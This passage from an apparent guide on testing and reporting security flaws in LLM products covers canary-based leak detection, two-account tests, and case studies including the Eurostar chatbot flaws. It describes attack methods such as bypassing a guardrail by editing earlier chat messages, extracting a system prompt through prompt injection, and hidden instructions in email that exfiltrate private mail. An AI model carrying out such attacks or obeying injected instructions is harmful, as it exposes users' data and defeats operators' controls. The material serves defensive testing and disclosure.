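A cooperating client can remove most of this uncertainty by adding a canary to the system prompt. If the model outputs the canary and the tester has never seen it, the model has disclosed part of the prompt.

Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, gave 363 models a system prompt containing a random 16-character string and an instruction never to reveal it. An AI agent, guided by a researcher, then tried to extract the string. The program between the agent and the models replaced the string with a placeholder whenever it appeared, so the agent could not have supplied the answer itself. Only an exact copy counted as a leak, and a random 16-character string is far too long to guess.

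The agent obtained the string from 296 models. Another 17 could not be tested, for example because they output only audio, and the remaining 50, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, did not reveal it. As Serpa and colleagues point out, this shows only that the attempts failed, since other techniques might work. A success shows that a model revealed a meaningless string at least once, but not how often it would do so or whether it would reveal text that is recognizably a customer's medical record.

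Random strings are also useful because translation leaves them unchanged. In many of the successful attempts, the reply was in another language, so ordinary sentences from the prompt would no longer match the original, but the string still did.

One canary confirms only the part of the prompt that contains it. A model can quote a genuine line and then invent ten more, so the client should put a different canary in each paragraph. These canaries show only which paragraphs the model drew on, so the client still has to compare the wording of the output with the prompt.

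An exact search will miss indirect leaks, as well as any canary that the model has split up, encoded or described. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), eight models each held a secret number and refused all 160 direct requests for it. Some denied having a secret. Yet programs that analysed the models' output detected leakage. A search for the number would not have helped, because secrets such as 7 and 42 often appear in ordinary text.

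A false statement can serve as a canary for detecting leaks in which the model paraphrases its instructions. *ContextLeak* (2025) uses sentences such as "The sun rises in the west" as well as strings of 64 random hexadecimal digits. A model might make the false claim for some other reason, so the tester has to repeat the same questions without the sentence in the prompt and compare how often the claim appears.

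### A test with two accounts

Canaries can also show whether one user can reach another's data. In the online shop, the client creates two ordinary customer accounts, A and B, that share no household or team features that would entitle B to see A's orders. The test then goes as follows.

1. The client generates a new random canary, searches the shop's records to make sure that it isn't there already, and writes down the time and where the value will go.
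2. Before storing it, the tester signs in as B and tries the planned attack, asking for the gift note on one of A's orders. The order has no note yet. If the assistant produces one anyway, the tester knows what its inventions look like.
3. The client signs in as A, saves the canary as the gift note and asks the assistant to read it back. This confirms that the assistant can reach gift notes at all.
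4. The tester signs in as B on a different device and starts a new conversation. The tester knows A's order number but has never seen the canary. As a control run, the tester first asks ordinary questions about B's own orders, to see whether the canary appears without an attack.
5. The tester repeats the attack and searches everything that B's browser receives for the canary, including data that the page does not display.
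6. The client checks the logs for the lookups that ran in B's session and what each one returned.

| Canary in B's reply? | Did a lookup in B's session return A's note? | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The shop's software gave A's data to B |
| Yes | No | The data reached B by another route, such as a shared cache, or the tester contaminated the test |
| No | Yes | The software failed to protect A's data, although the model did not repeat it |
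| No | No | This attempt failed, and any gift note in the reply is not A's |

A tester who reads only the chat can easily overlook the third row. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, ran a similar test on llama.cpp, a widely used program for running language models on one's own computer. Its server can save conversations and reload them later. The researchers found that the server checked whether a client had a valid key but not whether the saved conversation belonged to that client. In all 200 trials, client A saved a conversation containing a canary, and client B loaded it using a different key.

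When B then asked the model to continue the conversation, the canary appeared in only 126 of the 200 replies. Two of the four models, Gemma and Qwen, repeated it every time. Phi-4 repeated it in only one of 50 trials. The server had made the same mistake in all 50, but a tester who looked for the canary in the chat would probably have concluded that Phi-4's users were safe.

Response times can reveal a prompt even when its text is never displayed. To save time, a server may store its processing of a recent prompt's opening and reuse it when another prompt begins the same way. Ibrahim and colleagues found that Qwen started its reply after 47 milliseconds on average if the server had already processed the opening, and after 1,150 milliseconds if it had not. Another client could therefore send a guessed prompt and learn from the delay whether someone had recently sent the same one. The evidence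 for such a leak is a set of response times, with guesses that nobody had previously sent as the control.

### Real leaks that are hard to repeat

The two-account test works for leaks that a tester can trigger on purpose, but faults elsewhere in a service may mix up users' data only occasionally.

In March 2023, ChatGPT showed some users other users' data. Paganini reports on the news site Security Affairs that OpenAI accidentally introduced a server change on March 20 that caused a surge of cancelled requests to a cache, a temporary store of recent data. After a cancellation, a connection could return data meant for a different user. OpenAI notified the people affected and added checks that cached data matches the user requesting it.

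Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2025) describes a comparable fault in Vertex AI, a service through which companies use models from several developers. On September 23, 2025, Google found that the service had sent some responses to the wrong recipients. Some of its internal proxies, which relay messages, mishandled requests with a particular header, so a response could be sent as the answer to a later request. The fault did not affect Google's own Gemini models, and Google finished its repairs on September 28.

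A customer who received one of those responses would have seen a fluent answer to a question they had never asked. Resending their own question would almost certainly have produced a normal reply, because the fault depended on a header and on other people's traffic. Anyone who judged the report by whether they could reproduce the response would have mistaken a real leak for a hallucination.

### The notebook in Gemini's error output

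hCaptcha's *Research* (2026), published on February 18, covers a case that remains open. The company, best known for tests that tell humans from bots, was looking for privacy faults in the interface that lets programmers use Google's Gemini models. Its researchers deliberately triggered an error, and the response contained what looked like another user's coding prompt.

The text was a Jupyter notebook, a document that combines code with the results of running it. The code loaded 50,000 reviews, cleaned them and trained programs to tell positive ones from negative ones. The notebook also included a Windows folder path containing what appeared to be someone's first name.

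The researchers first considered whether they had supplied the notebook themselves. They had used no prompts about programming or machine learning, so it did not come from their input. They thought this also made a hallucination less likely, because they would have expected one to resemble their input more. But a model that receives empty or damaged input can still produce fluent text on almost any subject, which weakens this argument. Sending blank requests as a control would show what this model produces when the input is empty.

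They also searched online for the distinctive parts of the notebook and found no identical text. A match would have shown that the passage was public, but the lack of one does not rule out memorization. The notebook's figures fit a well-known film-review dataset that many people practice on, so the model could have blended several notebooks from its training data.

hCaptcha then checked whether the notebook made sense, and listed seven problems. At one point the code splits each review into a list of words, and the next step calls a function that does not work on lists. A real run would have stopped there, yet the notebook shows successful results. Later it reports a table of 40,000 by 146,144 numbers. At eight bytes per number, the table would take up about 46.8 gigabytes, and most computers would have run out of memory while creating it. In the notebook, the memory errors come only afterwards.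 The code also imports a component from "naive_identity_matrix", which does not exist, and gets predictions from a program whose training had apparently failed.

hCaptcha listed reasons for doubt on the other side as well. Someone could have edited the code after running it or pasted together pieces from several attempts, and the lines about memory errors could be handwritten notes. People also write bad notebooks without any help from a model, and someone with a broken notebook is just the sort of person who would send it to a coding assistant. The contradictions show that this text is not a faithful record of a single run. They point towards invention, the nonexistent component perhaps most of all, but they don't prove it.

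Google could not reproduce the behaviour and eventually concluded that it might be a hallucination. hCaptcha agrees that this is possible and doesn't claim to have found a leak. Its account includes the whole output so that readers can judge for themselves.

### The ChatGPT report that OpenAI's programme reopened

In another case, the reporter is much more confident than the public evidence allows. In *URGENT* (July 2026), the security researcher Adam Uzonyi describes an ordinary, non-malicious session in which ChatGPT gave him detailed information that had not come from his account or uploads. He believed it was a stranger's medical data. The report appears on Bugcrowd, the company that hosts OpenAI's bug bounty, and omits the prompts and all identifying details. This protects the possible patient but prevents outsiders from examining the text as they can with hCaptcha's notebook.

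According to Uzonyi's chronology, a reviewer closed his first report as "Not reproducible" and asked for proof of impact. Uzonyi sent a second report, which the programme marked as a duplicate, and then a third with "URGENT" in the title. The programme later reopened the closed report. OpenAI's side told him that a broader internal review had validated the underlying technical issue, which "occurred only in narrow conditions". The programme gave the report its highest priority, P1, awarded him $2,000 and marked the issue as fixed.

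OpenAI acknowledged that Uzonyi had seen unexpected output that appeared to contain potentially sensitive information unrelated to his conversation. Uzonyi's chronology makes clear that OpenAI did not confirm that the information was authentic, that it belonged to another user, or that it included personal or health data. But the abstract of the same document states that OpenAI confirmed the text was another user's real session and file data, and the conclusion describes exposed health information as a fact.

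He suggests that the cause may have been a shared cache that mixed up two users, or a document search that failed to check who owned a file. Both explanations are plausible, but he notes that OpenAI has confirmed neither. He thinks OpenAI probably compared the output with its records, but he infers this from how specific the output was.

The priority and the payment suggest that OpenAI found something serious, especially as its bounty rules exclude hallucinations. But a company can find a real fault while investigating a report without establishing where every sentence in the reporter's transcript came from. The public record supports the claim that OpenAI fixed a serious flaw after Uzonyi reported unexpected output, but not the claim that ChatGPT showed him a real patient's records.

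Uzonyi argues that if a report contains specific and coherent personal data, someone with access to the records should check it before anyone closes the report. This is a sensible rule for triage, but such detail is a poor test of whether the report is true, because hCaptcha's notebook was full of specific details too.

### Who can settle the question, and with which logs

An outside tester can prove a leak without the operator's help by reproducing it between two accounts they control. If account B receives a canary that only account A held, and the tester can rule out having passed it on, the model can't realistically have invented it. When text appeared only once and seems to belong to a stranger, usually only someone with access to the service's records can determine whether it leaked.

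The most useful record is the complete text that the model received for the request. If the suspicious passage is in that text, the operator needs to find which component put it there, so the logs should list every retrieved document, stored memory, cache entry and tool result, along with its owner. If the passage is not in the input, the operator should compare the reply the model generated with the one the user received. A difference points to a delivery fault like the one in Vertex AI, which the operator can trace if each proxy records which response it matched to which request. If the replies are the same and the passage was not in the input, the model either made it up or had memorized it from its training data.

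The records may be spread over several companies. The shop can see what its own server sent and received, but if the model's provider mixed up two customers, the shop's logs will contain only a strange reply, so the provider has to check its own proxies and caches. The company that trained the model can search the training data to check whether the model memorized a passage.

When the detailed records are incomplete, an operator can search other users' prompts and files for the passage. hCaptcha suggests that providers probably keep either the prompts or hashes of them, which would make a long and unusual prompt easy to find. But a hash of a whole prompt matches only if every character is the same, and hCaptcha's output broke off before the end, so an operator would need the text itself or hashes of many short overlapping passages.

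Keeping logs of conversations creates a privacy risk. Ibrahim and colleagues found canaries in an unencrypted log written by LM Studio, a program for running models locally, days after the conversations had ended. Companies have good reasons to delete such logs quickly, but they then can't use them to check old reports. It therefore helps if the reporter sends the account name, the exact time, any request number and the unedited response straight away.

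If the records no longer exist by the time anyone checks, the origin of the text is unknown. A triage team should give that as the reason for closing the report, instead of calling the text a hallucination.

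## Showing which boundary was crossed and who is harmed

A leak, like a command that runs inside OpenAI's sandbox, can be real but harmless. For example, the shop's assistant might disclose a system prompt that contains only the refund policy and an instruction to be polite. The tester still has to show how one person could use the leak to harm another.

### Turning an observation into a claim

A report can usually show which boundary was crossed and who is harmed in one sentence that names the attacker, the victim, the boundary, the forbidden result and the conditions the attack needs. For a shop's assistant, the sentence might be: "Any signed-in customer who knows an order number can get the assistant to show the gift note on another customer's order, although the server should return only the customer's own orders." The client can check each part separately, and weak claims often lack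 one of them.

An attack has to give the attacker something they didn't already have, as Microsoft's example of the Windows administrator shows. The victim has to be someone other than the attacker, but can be the operator, for example when a customer gets the assistant to pay a refund they aren't owed.

The boundary has to be a limit that the client intends to enforce. If the shop lets members of a household see each other's orders, an assistant that shows a woman her husband's gift note is working as designed, even if it spoils the surprise. The tester can look for the rule in the product's documentation or ask the client.

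Testers often report the technique they used instead of the forbidden result it produced. For example, "Prompt injection succeeded" describes a method, but the client needs to know what the attacker then read, changed or sent.

The conditions are everything else that must be true for the attack to work, such as a particular setting or a victim who clicks a link. They affect how serious a flaw is, and sometimes they mean there is no flaw. For example, if an attack on an account works only for someone who has its password, the attacker could just sign in. Needing an order number is barely an obstacle if the shop numbers its orders in sequence, but it would stop most attackers if the numbers were long and random.

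A tester can fill in all five headings Microsoft's red team uses without saying who was harmed or which boundary was crossed, so it helps to state both.

### From one's own chat to someone else's account

The table ranks common outcomes for a feature like the shop's assistant, from least to most serious.

| Outcome | Who is harmed | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A user steers their own chat off topic | Usually nobody, though the operator pays for the replies | A cost or effect beyond the chat |
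| A user obtains the system prompt | Nobody, unless it contains something sensitive | A match with the real prompt, and a secret in it that works |
| A user's own browser runs code that the user put in the chat | Nobody else | The same code running in a second person's browser |
| An attacker's text or link appears in another user's chat | That user | The text arriving in a second test account |
| An attacker reads another user's data | That user | A canary from one test account appearing in another |
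| An attacker acts on another user's account | That user, and often the operator | A changed record in the second account |

The order is approximate because the number of people affected and the kind of data also matter. Reading a million medical records is worse than changing one delivery note. Control of the server would usually rank above everything in the table, because it can give an attacker access to every account.

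### The four Eurostar findings

Security specialists disagreed publicly about where one case belongs on this scale. In December 2025, the British security company Pen Test Partners published four flaws in the customer chatbot of Eurostar, which runs trains between Britain and the European mainland. Willing (2025), in *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds*, quotes at length from the account by Ross Donald, the tester who found them. Michael D'Angelo, who works on Promptfoo, an open-source tool for red teaming language models, replied that most of what Donald had shown was not a vulnerability. He called it a mixture of normal model behaviour, ways to make the system sturdier and one minor web bug.

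The first finding was a way around the chatbot's guardrail, a filter that blocks disallowed requests before they reach the model. The user's browser sent the whole conversation to the server each time, but the server checked only the newest message. Donald could therefore write a harmless last message and alter the earlier ones, which went to the model unchecked.

This shows a real programming mistake, because a server should not trust a history that the user can edit. D'Angelo agreed but asked what the bypass allowed an attacker to do. The chatbot answered general enquiries and had no special privileges, so the attacker could only get different text in their own chat. He thought the bypass would matter if the guardrail controlled what each user was allowed to do. A determined user could perhaps also have used the chatbot as a free general-purpose assistant at Eurostar's expense, but Donald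 did not report testing that.

Donald then used prompt injection to get the chatbot to reveal its system prompt and the name of its underlying model. He said this exposed no other user's data, but warned that knowing the chatbot's instructions could help with later attacks, especially once it handled bookings or loyalty accounts. D'Angelo pointed out that Anthropic and xAI publish system prompts for their own products, and that nothing in Donald's report showed what an attacker would gain from Eurostar's.

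The observation itself is also somewhat doubtful. A model's statement of its own name is weak evidence, since 11 models in *Just Ask* named the wrong developer. The prompt is more believable because it contained an instruction to format links as HTML, and the chatbot did format them that way. Eurostar could have settled the matter by comparing the reported prompt with the real one.

The third finding is the strongest. The website displayed the model's HTML without removing anything dangerous, and Donald got the model to produce HTML of his choice. He used harmless examples, but the HTML could have included a program for the browser to run. In cross-site scripting (XSS), an attacker puts such a program into a page that someone else views, where it can act with that person's access. Donald had shown only self-XSS, in which the program runs in the browser of the person who put it there.

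He warned that a real attacker could put malicious code or false links inside what looked like a genuine Eurostar answer. But no victim had seen such an answer. The attack would require victims to tamper with their own chats, and an attacker who could persuade a stranger to do that would probably have easier ways to steal from them. D'Angelo accepted that Eurostar should fix the bug, and listed ways it could become serious. For example, if a support agent opened the conversation in their own browser, the attacker's code might run there.

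Testers sometimes turn a display problem into something much worse. Quarkslab's *From prompt to pwned* describes a commissioned test in which the testers noticed how a chat handled image markup, then combined the model's behaviour with ordinary web bugs to gain administrator access. The Eurostar report lacked this kind of result.

The last finding was supposed to identify a victim, which the earlier findings had not done. Each conversation and message had an identifier, normally a long code called a UUID, but the server also accepted simple values such as "1" or "hello". Donald wrote that this, together with the HTML flaw, gave "a clear path" to an attack in which one user's code is replayed in another user's chat, but he did not carry out the attack.

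The attack would also have required the server to store conversations and send them to anyone who supplied the identifier, and the victim's browser to request the attacker's conversation. If Eurostar used the common random kind of UUID, which has 122 random bits, there are about 5 × 10^36 possible identifiers, so a single guess would have roughly a 2 in 10^31 chance of matching one of a million stored conversations. An attacker could avoid guessing by storing a conversation under "hello", but an ordinary visitor's browser would not normally request "hello" unless a link could make it do so. The path is possible, but too many of its steps are untested to call it "clear".

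D'Angelo's classification fits the published evidence better than the word "vulnerabilities" does. Eurostar told City AM that the chatbot had no access to other systems and that a customer login protected all data. Eurostar had an interest in saying this, but Pen Test Partners did not claim otherwise. City AM's headline, *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*, still presented the projected harm as though it had happened, which goes well beyond the facts in the article.

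### Reporting a weakness before the feature grows

Donald still had good reason to report the flaw. He argued that the bigger risk would come when Eurostar let the chatbot handle personal data or account details, and companies keep adding tools to their chatbots. A team that later connects the booking system may not know that the server trusts an editable chat history, and nobody may think to test it again. The mistake is also much easier to fix while it is harmless, and D'Angelo himself called the recommended fixes sound.

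Eurostar's handling of the report strengthens the case for early warning. Pen Test Partners first wrote on June 11, 2025, and got no answer, even after a reminder a week later. Eurostar then changed how it received reports and could find no record of the original. According to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025), a Eurostar security executive suggested that continuing to draw attention to the issue could look like blackmail. If the chatbot had been able to change bookings that summer, customers would have been at risk all that time. Willing reports that the company confirmed the fixes before it published, but Donald wrote that he still did not know whether Eurostar had fixed everything.

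Almost any flaw can be rated critical if the tester is allowed to imagine the rest of the system. For example, the poem-writing assistant from earlier would be dangerous if it had access to a bank account. A client who receives 30 findings, all rated by the harm they might someday allow, can't tell which ones are urgent.

A report can rate a flaw on its current impact and separately name the future condition that would make it dangerous. This warns the client without inflating the rating. The Eurostar report, for example, could have rated the unchecked history as low and added, "Fix this before the chatbot can read or change a booking." The client could then attach the finding to the project that would add those abilities, which a vague warning like "Could become critical in future" would not let them do.

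### Showing harm without touching anyone's data

Donald had a good reason for not completing the replay attack. Pen Test Partners said it did not try to access other users' conversations or personal data, and D'Angelo noted that such testing would have been out of scope. Eurostar had not hired Pen Test Partners, so the permission to test came from Eurostar's public disclosure programme, and such programmes usually allow much less than a contract would.

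Other companies set similar limits. OpenAI tells testers to interact only with their own accounts unless it has authorized something else. If a flaw exposes other people's data, testers must stop testing, report it immediately and delete all copies of the data. They can still report when the exposure happened so the company can find the event in its records.

These limits explain why a report has no evidence of harm to another user, but the recipient still can't treat that harm as proven. The tester can usually play both attacker and victim. In the Eurostar case, this would have required two separate browsers and Eurostar's permission. In the first browser, the tester would plant harmless HTML in a conversation to display a canary. The tester would then try to make the second browser load that conversation and check whether the canary appears.

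If the canary appeared, the server would have failed to separate the two users. But if the tester had to copy the first browser's identifier into the second by hand to make it appear, the report would still have to explain how a real victim's browser would come to use that identifier. Test accounts can prove that a boundary fails, but a report often has to show separately how the failure would affect an unsuspecting victim.

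The same approach works for actions. Suppose a tester suspects that one customer can use the shop's assistant to change the delivery address on another customer's order.

1. The client creates customers A and B with ordinary permissions, and an order for A whose address is an invented street with a canary in its name.
2. The client records the order as it stands in the order system, outside the chat.
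3. As a control run, the tester signs in as B and asks the assistant to change the address on one of B's own orders. The client checks that B's order has changed and A's has not.
4. The tester, still signed in as B, tries to change A's order to a second invented address with a different canary.
5. The client looks at A's order again and finds the log entry for the change, including the account that requested it.
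6. The client restores the original address and cancels the order before anyone packs it.

If A's order now has the second address and the change is logged under B's session, an ordinary customer has changed another customer's order, whatever the assistant replied. The control run is needed because a failed attack means little if the assistant can't change any address at all.

Some actions, such as sending a message to every customer, are too dangerous to carry out on a live system, even with a test account. The client can limit the recipient list to test addresses, or block the final step and record the request that reaches it. If the final step is blocked, the report should state that the message was never sent.

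Testing indirect prompt injection takes more care because the person playing the victim has to behave like a normal user. To test an email assistant, the client can place a message containing a canary in a test mailbox, and the tester can send that mailbox another message with hidden instructions. The victim then asks the assistant for a summary of today's mail. If the canary reaches a server the tester controls, but doesn't in a control run without the hidden instructions, then those instructions caused private mail to leave the mailbox. If the victim had told the assistant to follow any instructions in the mail, the test wouldn't show that a boundary was crossed, because the user would have given the attacker's instructions permission to run.

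A single planted record is usually enough to show that a boundary was crossed. In the Synack case, the client could have added one fictional employee under a name that Pandya didn't know. Retrieving that record would have been better evidence than the ten rows from the "person" table and would have exposed nobody. The tester also doesn't need to download a thousand records to show that a thousand are at risk. If the client's programmers find that the lookup never checks who owns a record, they can count the affected records themselves.

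Tests with planted records can mislead because the test setup may differ from the real one. A test account may have administrator rights, in which case an attack from it doesn't show that a customer could do the same. A separate copy of the website may lack a check that protects the live site, or have an extra one. The client should therefore give test accounts the same rights as ordinary customers, and repeat important results on the live system where that is safe.

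### What OpenAI, Google and GitHub ask for

Recipients differ in how much harm they want a report to show and in what they count as harm. OpenAI's security bounty excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations unless they have a directly verifiable security impact. Findings at the lowest priority, "informational", receive neither money nor points.

OpenAI (2026) added a separate Safety Bug Bounty in March for risks that may not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. It covers attacker text that hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak the user's sensitive information or do something harmful, if the attack works at least half the time. For other potentially harmful actions by an agent, a report must indicate "plausible and material harm", a lower standard than a demonstrated loss. Ordinary jailbreaks are out of scope here too, although OpenAI sometimes runs private campaigns on particular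 dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

Google organizes its AI programme, which it launched in October 2025, by what happens to the victim. The categories listed in SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* include changing a victim's account or data, leaking sensitive information without the user's approval, manipulating a victim's AI environment in a lasting way, stealing a model's parameters and using server features without authorization. Google pays up to $20,000 for changes to a victim's account or data in its most important products, such as Search and the Gemini apps, and up to $15,000 for leaks of sensitive data from them. The last two rows of the table of outcomes above follow the same order.

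Google's category for injected HTML that helps with phishing closely fits the Eurostar dispute. Such HTML can qualify only if it persists, reaches other users and makes a convincing attack on a Google-branded site that carries no warning about user content. Donald's HTML had reached only his own chat.

Google excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues as such, and TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* adds hallucinations to the list. Google probably pays for the result and not the technique, which would explain why it excludes prompt injection even though an attacker may use it to change a victim's account. In its earlier review of its first year of AI bounties, Google gave a related reason for excluding jailbreaks, saying that they typically affect only the user's own session. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*,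 reporters must also verify their reports themselves and demonstrate a clear threat in plain language.

GitHub raised its standard in May 2026 after a sharp increase in reports that showed no real impact. It now asks for a working proof of concept that demonstrates exploitation, and treats a report as incomplete if the reporter only claims that something "could lead to" harm. If a report has no significant security impact but still prompts a fix, the reporter gets branded merchandise instead of money. Under this rule, Donald would probably have received merchandise for reporting Eurostar's HTML bug.

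GitHub also draws the boundary differently from OpenAI. If a user gives an AI tool content that contains a prompt injection, GitHub generally considers this the user's responsibility, because the user chose to trust the content. It applies the same reasoning to someone who downloads and runs a malicious project.

The comparison is only partly convincing. Someone who runs a stranger's program has asked the computer to carry out its instructions, whereas someone who asks an assistant to summarize a stranger's project has not agreed to let the project's author read their private files. The injected instructions may also be invisible to anyone viewing the page normally. However, GitHub hosts over 600 million projects and can't vouch for all of them, and it does invite reports of attacks that bypass a real security control without requiring the user to trust malicious content. A tester who reports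 an injection to GitHub should therefore identify the control that failed, such as a confirmation step that the agent skipped.

The three companies would probably treat the same events as follows.

| Event | OpenAI | Google | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user jailbreaks their own chat | No reward, outside private campaigns | Out of scope; report through the product | No reward without demonstrated security impact |
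| Text in a document hijacks the assistant of a user who opened it | In scope for the safety bounty if reliable | Depends on what happens to the victim's account or data | Usually the user's responsibility |
| One user reads another's private data | In scope for the security bounty | In scope as a leak of sensitive data | In scope with a working proof of concept |

Requiring reporters to demonstrate exploitation can shut out real flaws whose impact is hard to show. In IT Brew's *Is AI decimating the bug bounty industry?*, Daniel Andrew of the security company Intruder acknowledges this but expects most of the lost reports to be less important ones. That seems plausible for a bug like Eurostar's. It seems less plausible for a serious fault like the one that mixed up customers' responses in Google's Vertex AI, which an outsider could hardly have reproduced on request.

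Rules also change quickly, so a tester should reread them on the day of submission. GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme in July, only two months after announcing the stricter criteria (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). In October, Google froze the bounty for its open-source software, not its AI programme, because of poorly researched AI-generated reports (Garland, 2026, *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*).

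A finding can be true even if it was rejected under such rules or has no CVE number. OpenAI (2025) generally assigns these catalogue numbers only to exploitable and important flaws in software it distributes, not to problems on its own servers. It could therefore fix a serious leak between two ChatGPT users and pay the person who reported it without assigning a CVE number.

### Putting a number on severity

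Clients often also want a score to help them decide what to fix first. They usually use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, an international association of security teams. Its base score runs from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, which many reports still use, the scorer answers questions about how difficult the attack is and rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as none, low or high. Each answer has a fixed numerical value.

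Suppose a customer can read everyone's order records through the shop's assistant. The attack works over the internet (0.85), needs no special circumstances (0.77), requires an ordinary account (0.62) and needs no action by the victim (0.85). The loss of confidentiality is high (0.56), and there is no other impact.

ease of attack = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.835

harm = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595

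The sum is 6.430, and CVSS rounds up to the next tenth, so the score is 6.5. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or above are critical. If all three losses are "none", the score is 0 no matter how easy the attack is.

| Claim | Losses | CVSS 3.1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can obtain a system prompt with nothing sensitive in it | None | 0.0 |
| The same leak, if the scorer counts the prompt as confidential | Low confidentiality | 5.3 |
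| An attacker's code runs in another visitor's browser after the visitor opens a page | Low confidentiality and integrity | 6.1 |
| A customer can read all customers' orders | High confidentiality | 6.5 |
| A customer can also change them | High confidentiality and integrity | 8.1 |
| Anyone can run any command on the server | High for all three | 9.8 |

The first two rows describe the same event. Their scores differ only because of one judgment about whether the operator lost anything when the prompt was disclosed, so a report that gives a score should also explain the judgments behind it. Eurostar's HTML bug could likewise score about 6.1 for the attack that Donald projected and 0 for the one he demonstrated.

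More importantly, the scorer assumes the claimed event happened. The invented server break-in that Kang investigated would get 9.8 if the scorer believed the screenshot. Version 3.1 has an optional adjustment called Report Confidence, but even its lowest setting, "unknown", only multiplies the score by 0.92, which lowers 9.8 to 9.1, still critical. Version 4.0, from 2023, dropped the adjustment. A client should therefore settle whether the event happened before anyone calculates a score.

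CVSS 4.0 introduced separate ratings for harm to the flawed system and harm to other systems. This suits language-model features, because an assistant's tools can damage a payment system while the assistant itself is unharmed. But neither 4.0 nor 3.1 has a field for a measured success rate. The closest metric in 3.1 is attack complexity, which is rated only low or high and can't show the difference between an attack that works nine times in ten and one that works once in fifty.

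OWASP has been developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) to account for the risk that agents add to a conventional flaw. Version 0.5, from 2025, scores an agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten traits, such as autonomy, access to tools, memory and unpredictability. The scorer adds up these scores, averages the total with the CVSS base score and multiplies the result by a factor for how far attackers have got in exploiting the flaw.

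The traits are relevant, since an injected instruction can do far more damage in an agent that works unsupervised, but averaging their total with the CVSS score can give odd results. Leaving the last factor aside, a flaw with a CVSS score of 0 in an agent with a trait total of 8 would get 4.0, even though the flaw harms nobody. A flaw that scores 9.8 in a simple chatbot with a trait total of 1 would drop to 5.4, even if it gives an attacker full control of the server. The score also includes the agent's general unpredictability but not how often the reported attack succeeds.

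Jailbreaks are hard to fit into either system. A user might get a model to write code for attacking someone else's computers while the product keeps every customer's data safe, and that jailbreak would score 0 under CVSS. The 2026 Cyber Jailbreak Severity draft covers rating jailbreaks in cybersecurity. A high rating under that draft would not show that the shop's assistant had exposed any orders, so a report that covers both problems should rate them separately.

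## Repeated trials and automated scoring

CVSS has no field for how often an attack works, so a report has to state that separately. The shop's assistant may reveal another customer's gift note in one conversation and refuse in the next, even if the tester types the same words.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, to see how often the outcome changed. The runs differed in random seed, which determines the random choices, and in temperature, which controls how readily the model picks less likely continuations. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got a mixture of refusals, partial compliance and full compliance. At temperature zero a model should always pick the likeliest continuation, but 5% to 12% of the requests still got mixed outcomes over five runs. Larsen attributes this to rounding differences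 in the hardware and to inconsistency in the model that classified the answers.

A single run still usually matched the result of repeated sampling, doing so in 92.5% of cases for Llama 3.1 8B. But the models refused most of these requests almost every time. Their behaviour was much less stable on requests they sometimes complied with, and a newly discovered attack is probably more like those requests.

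A single leaked canary proves that the boundary failed, even if no later attempt succeeds, but it is weak evidence of how often the attack works. An attack that works 5% of the time will succeed on the first try for one tester in twenty, and a tester who made 100 attempts can report only the one that succeeded. The report therefore has to give the total number of attempts, including failures.

### What 15 successes in 20 runs establish

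If a tester runs the gift-note attack 20 times, each in a new conversation, and the canary appears 15 times, the observed success rate is 75%. The true rate, meaning the share of successes over a very large number of runs, could be higher or lower. A confidence interval gives a plausible range for it.

The Wilson interval, a common choice for small samples, contains every true rate p that is reasonably compatible with the observed rate r in n runs:

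|r − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The square root is the typical random variation in the observed rate, and the factor 1.96 makes this a 95% interval. If testers used the method in many experiments, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. Solving for p with z = 1.96 gives the two ends:

(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For r = 0.75 and n = 20, the interval is (0.846 ± 0.213)/1.192, or about 53% to 89%. With 75 successes in 100 runs, it would be 66% to 82%, so using five times as many runs only roughly halves the width.

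The control run needs repeating too. A random canary will practically never appear without a leak, but some signs of a successful attack also occur in normal use. If an assistant opens an outside link in 15 of 20 runs with hidden instructions and in 12 of 20 runs without them, the control's interval is 39% to 78%. This overlaps much of the attack's interval, so the hidden instructions may have made no difference.

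The tester should choose the number of runs in advance, because someone who keeps going until the rate looks impressive will overstate it.

### Retesting after a fix

If an attack succeeds with probability p on each attempt, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n, which grows quickly even for an unreliable attack.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
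|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 99% |
| 10% | 65% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The same formula shows how little a clean retest can prove. Suppose the client changes the assistant's instructions and the tester repeats the attack 20 times without success. To find the highest true rate that is still plausible, set the chance of 20 failures to 5%:

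(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139

The true rate could therefore still be as high as about 14%. This is a one-sided 95% bound, since the tester only wants to know how high the rate might be. At that rate, an attacker with ten attempts would succeed at least once 78% of the time. If all n attempts fail, the bound is about 3/n, so ruling out a rate above 5% takes about 60 failed attempts, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300.

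Very small samples can also hide differences between models. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) found that four models looked similar with three or fewer samples per prompt but failed at clearly different rates with 20 to 100.

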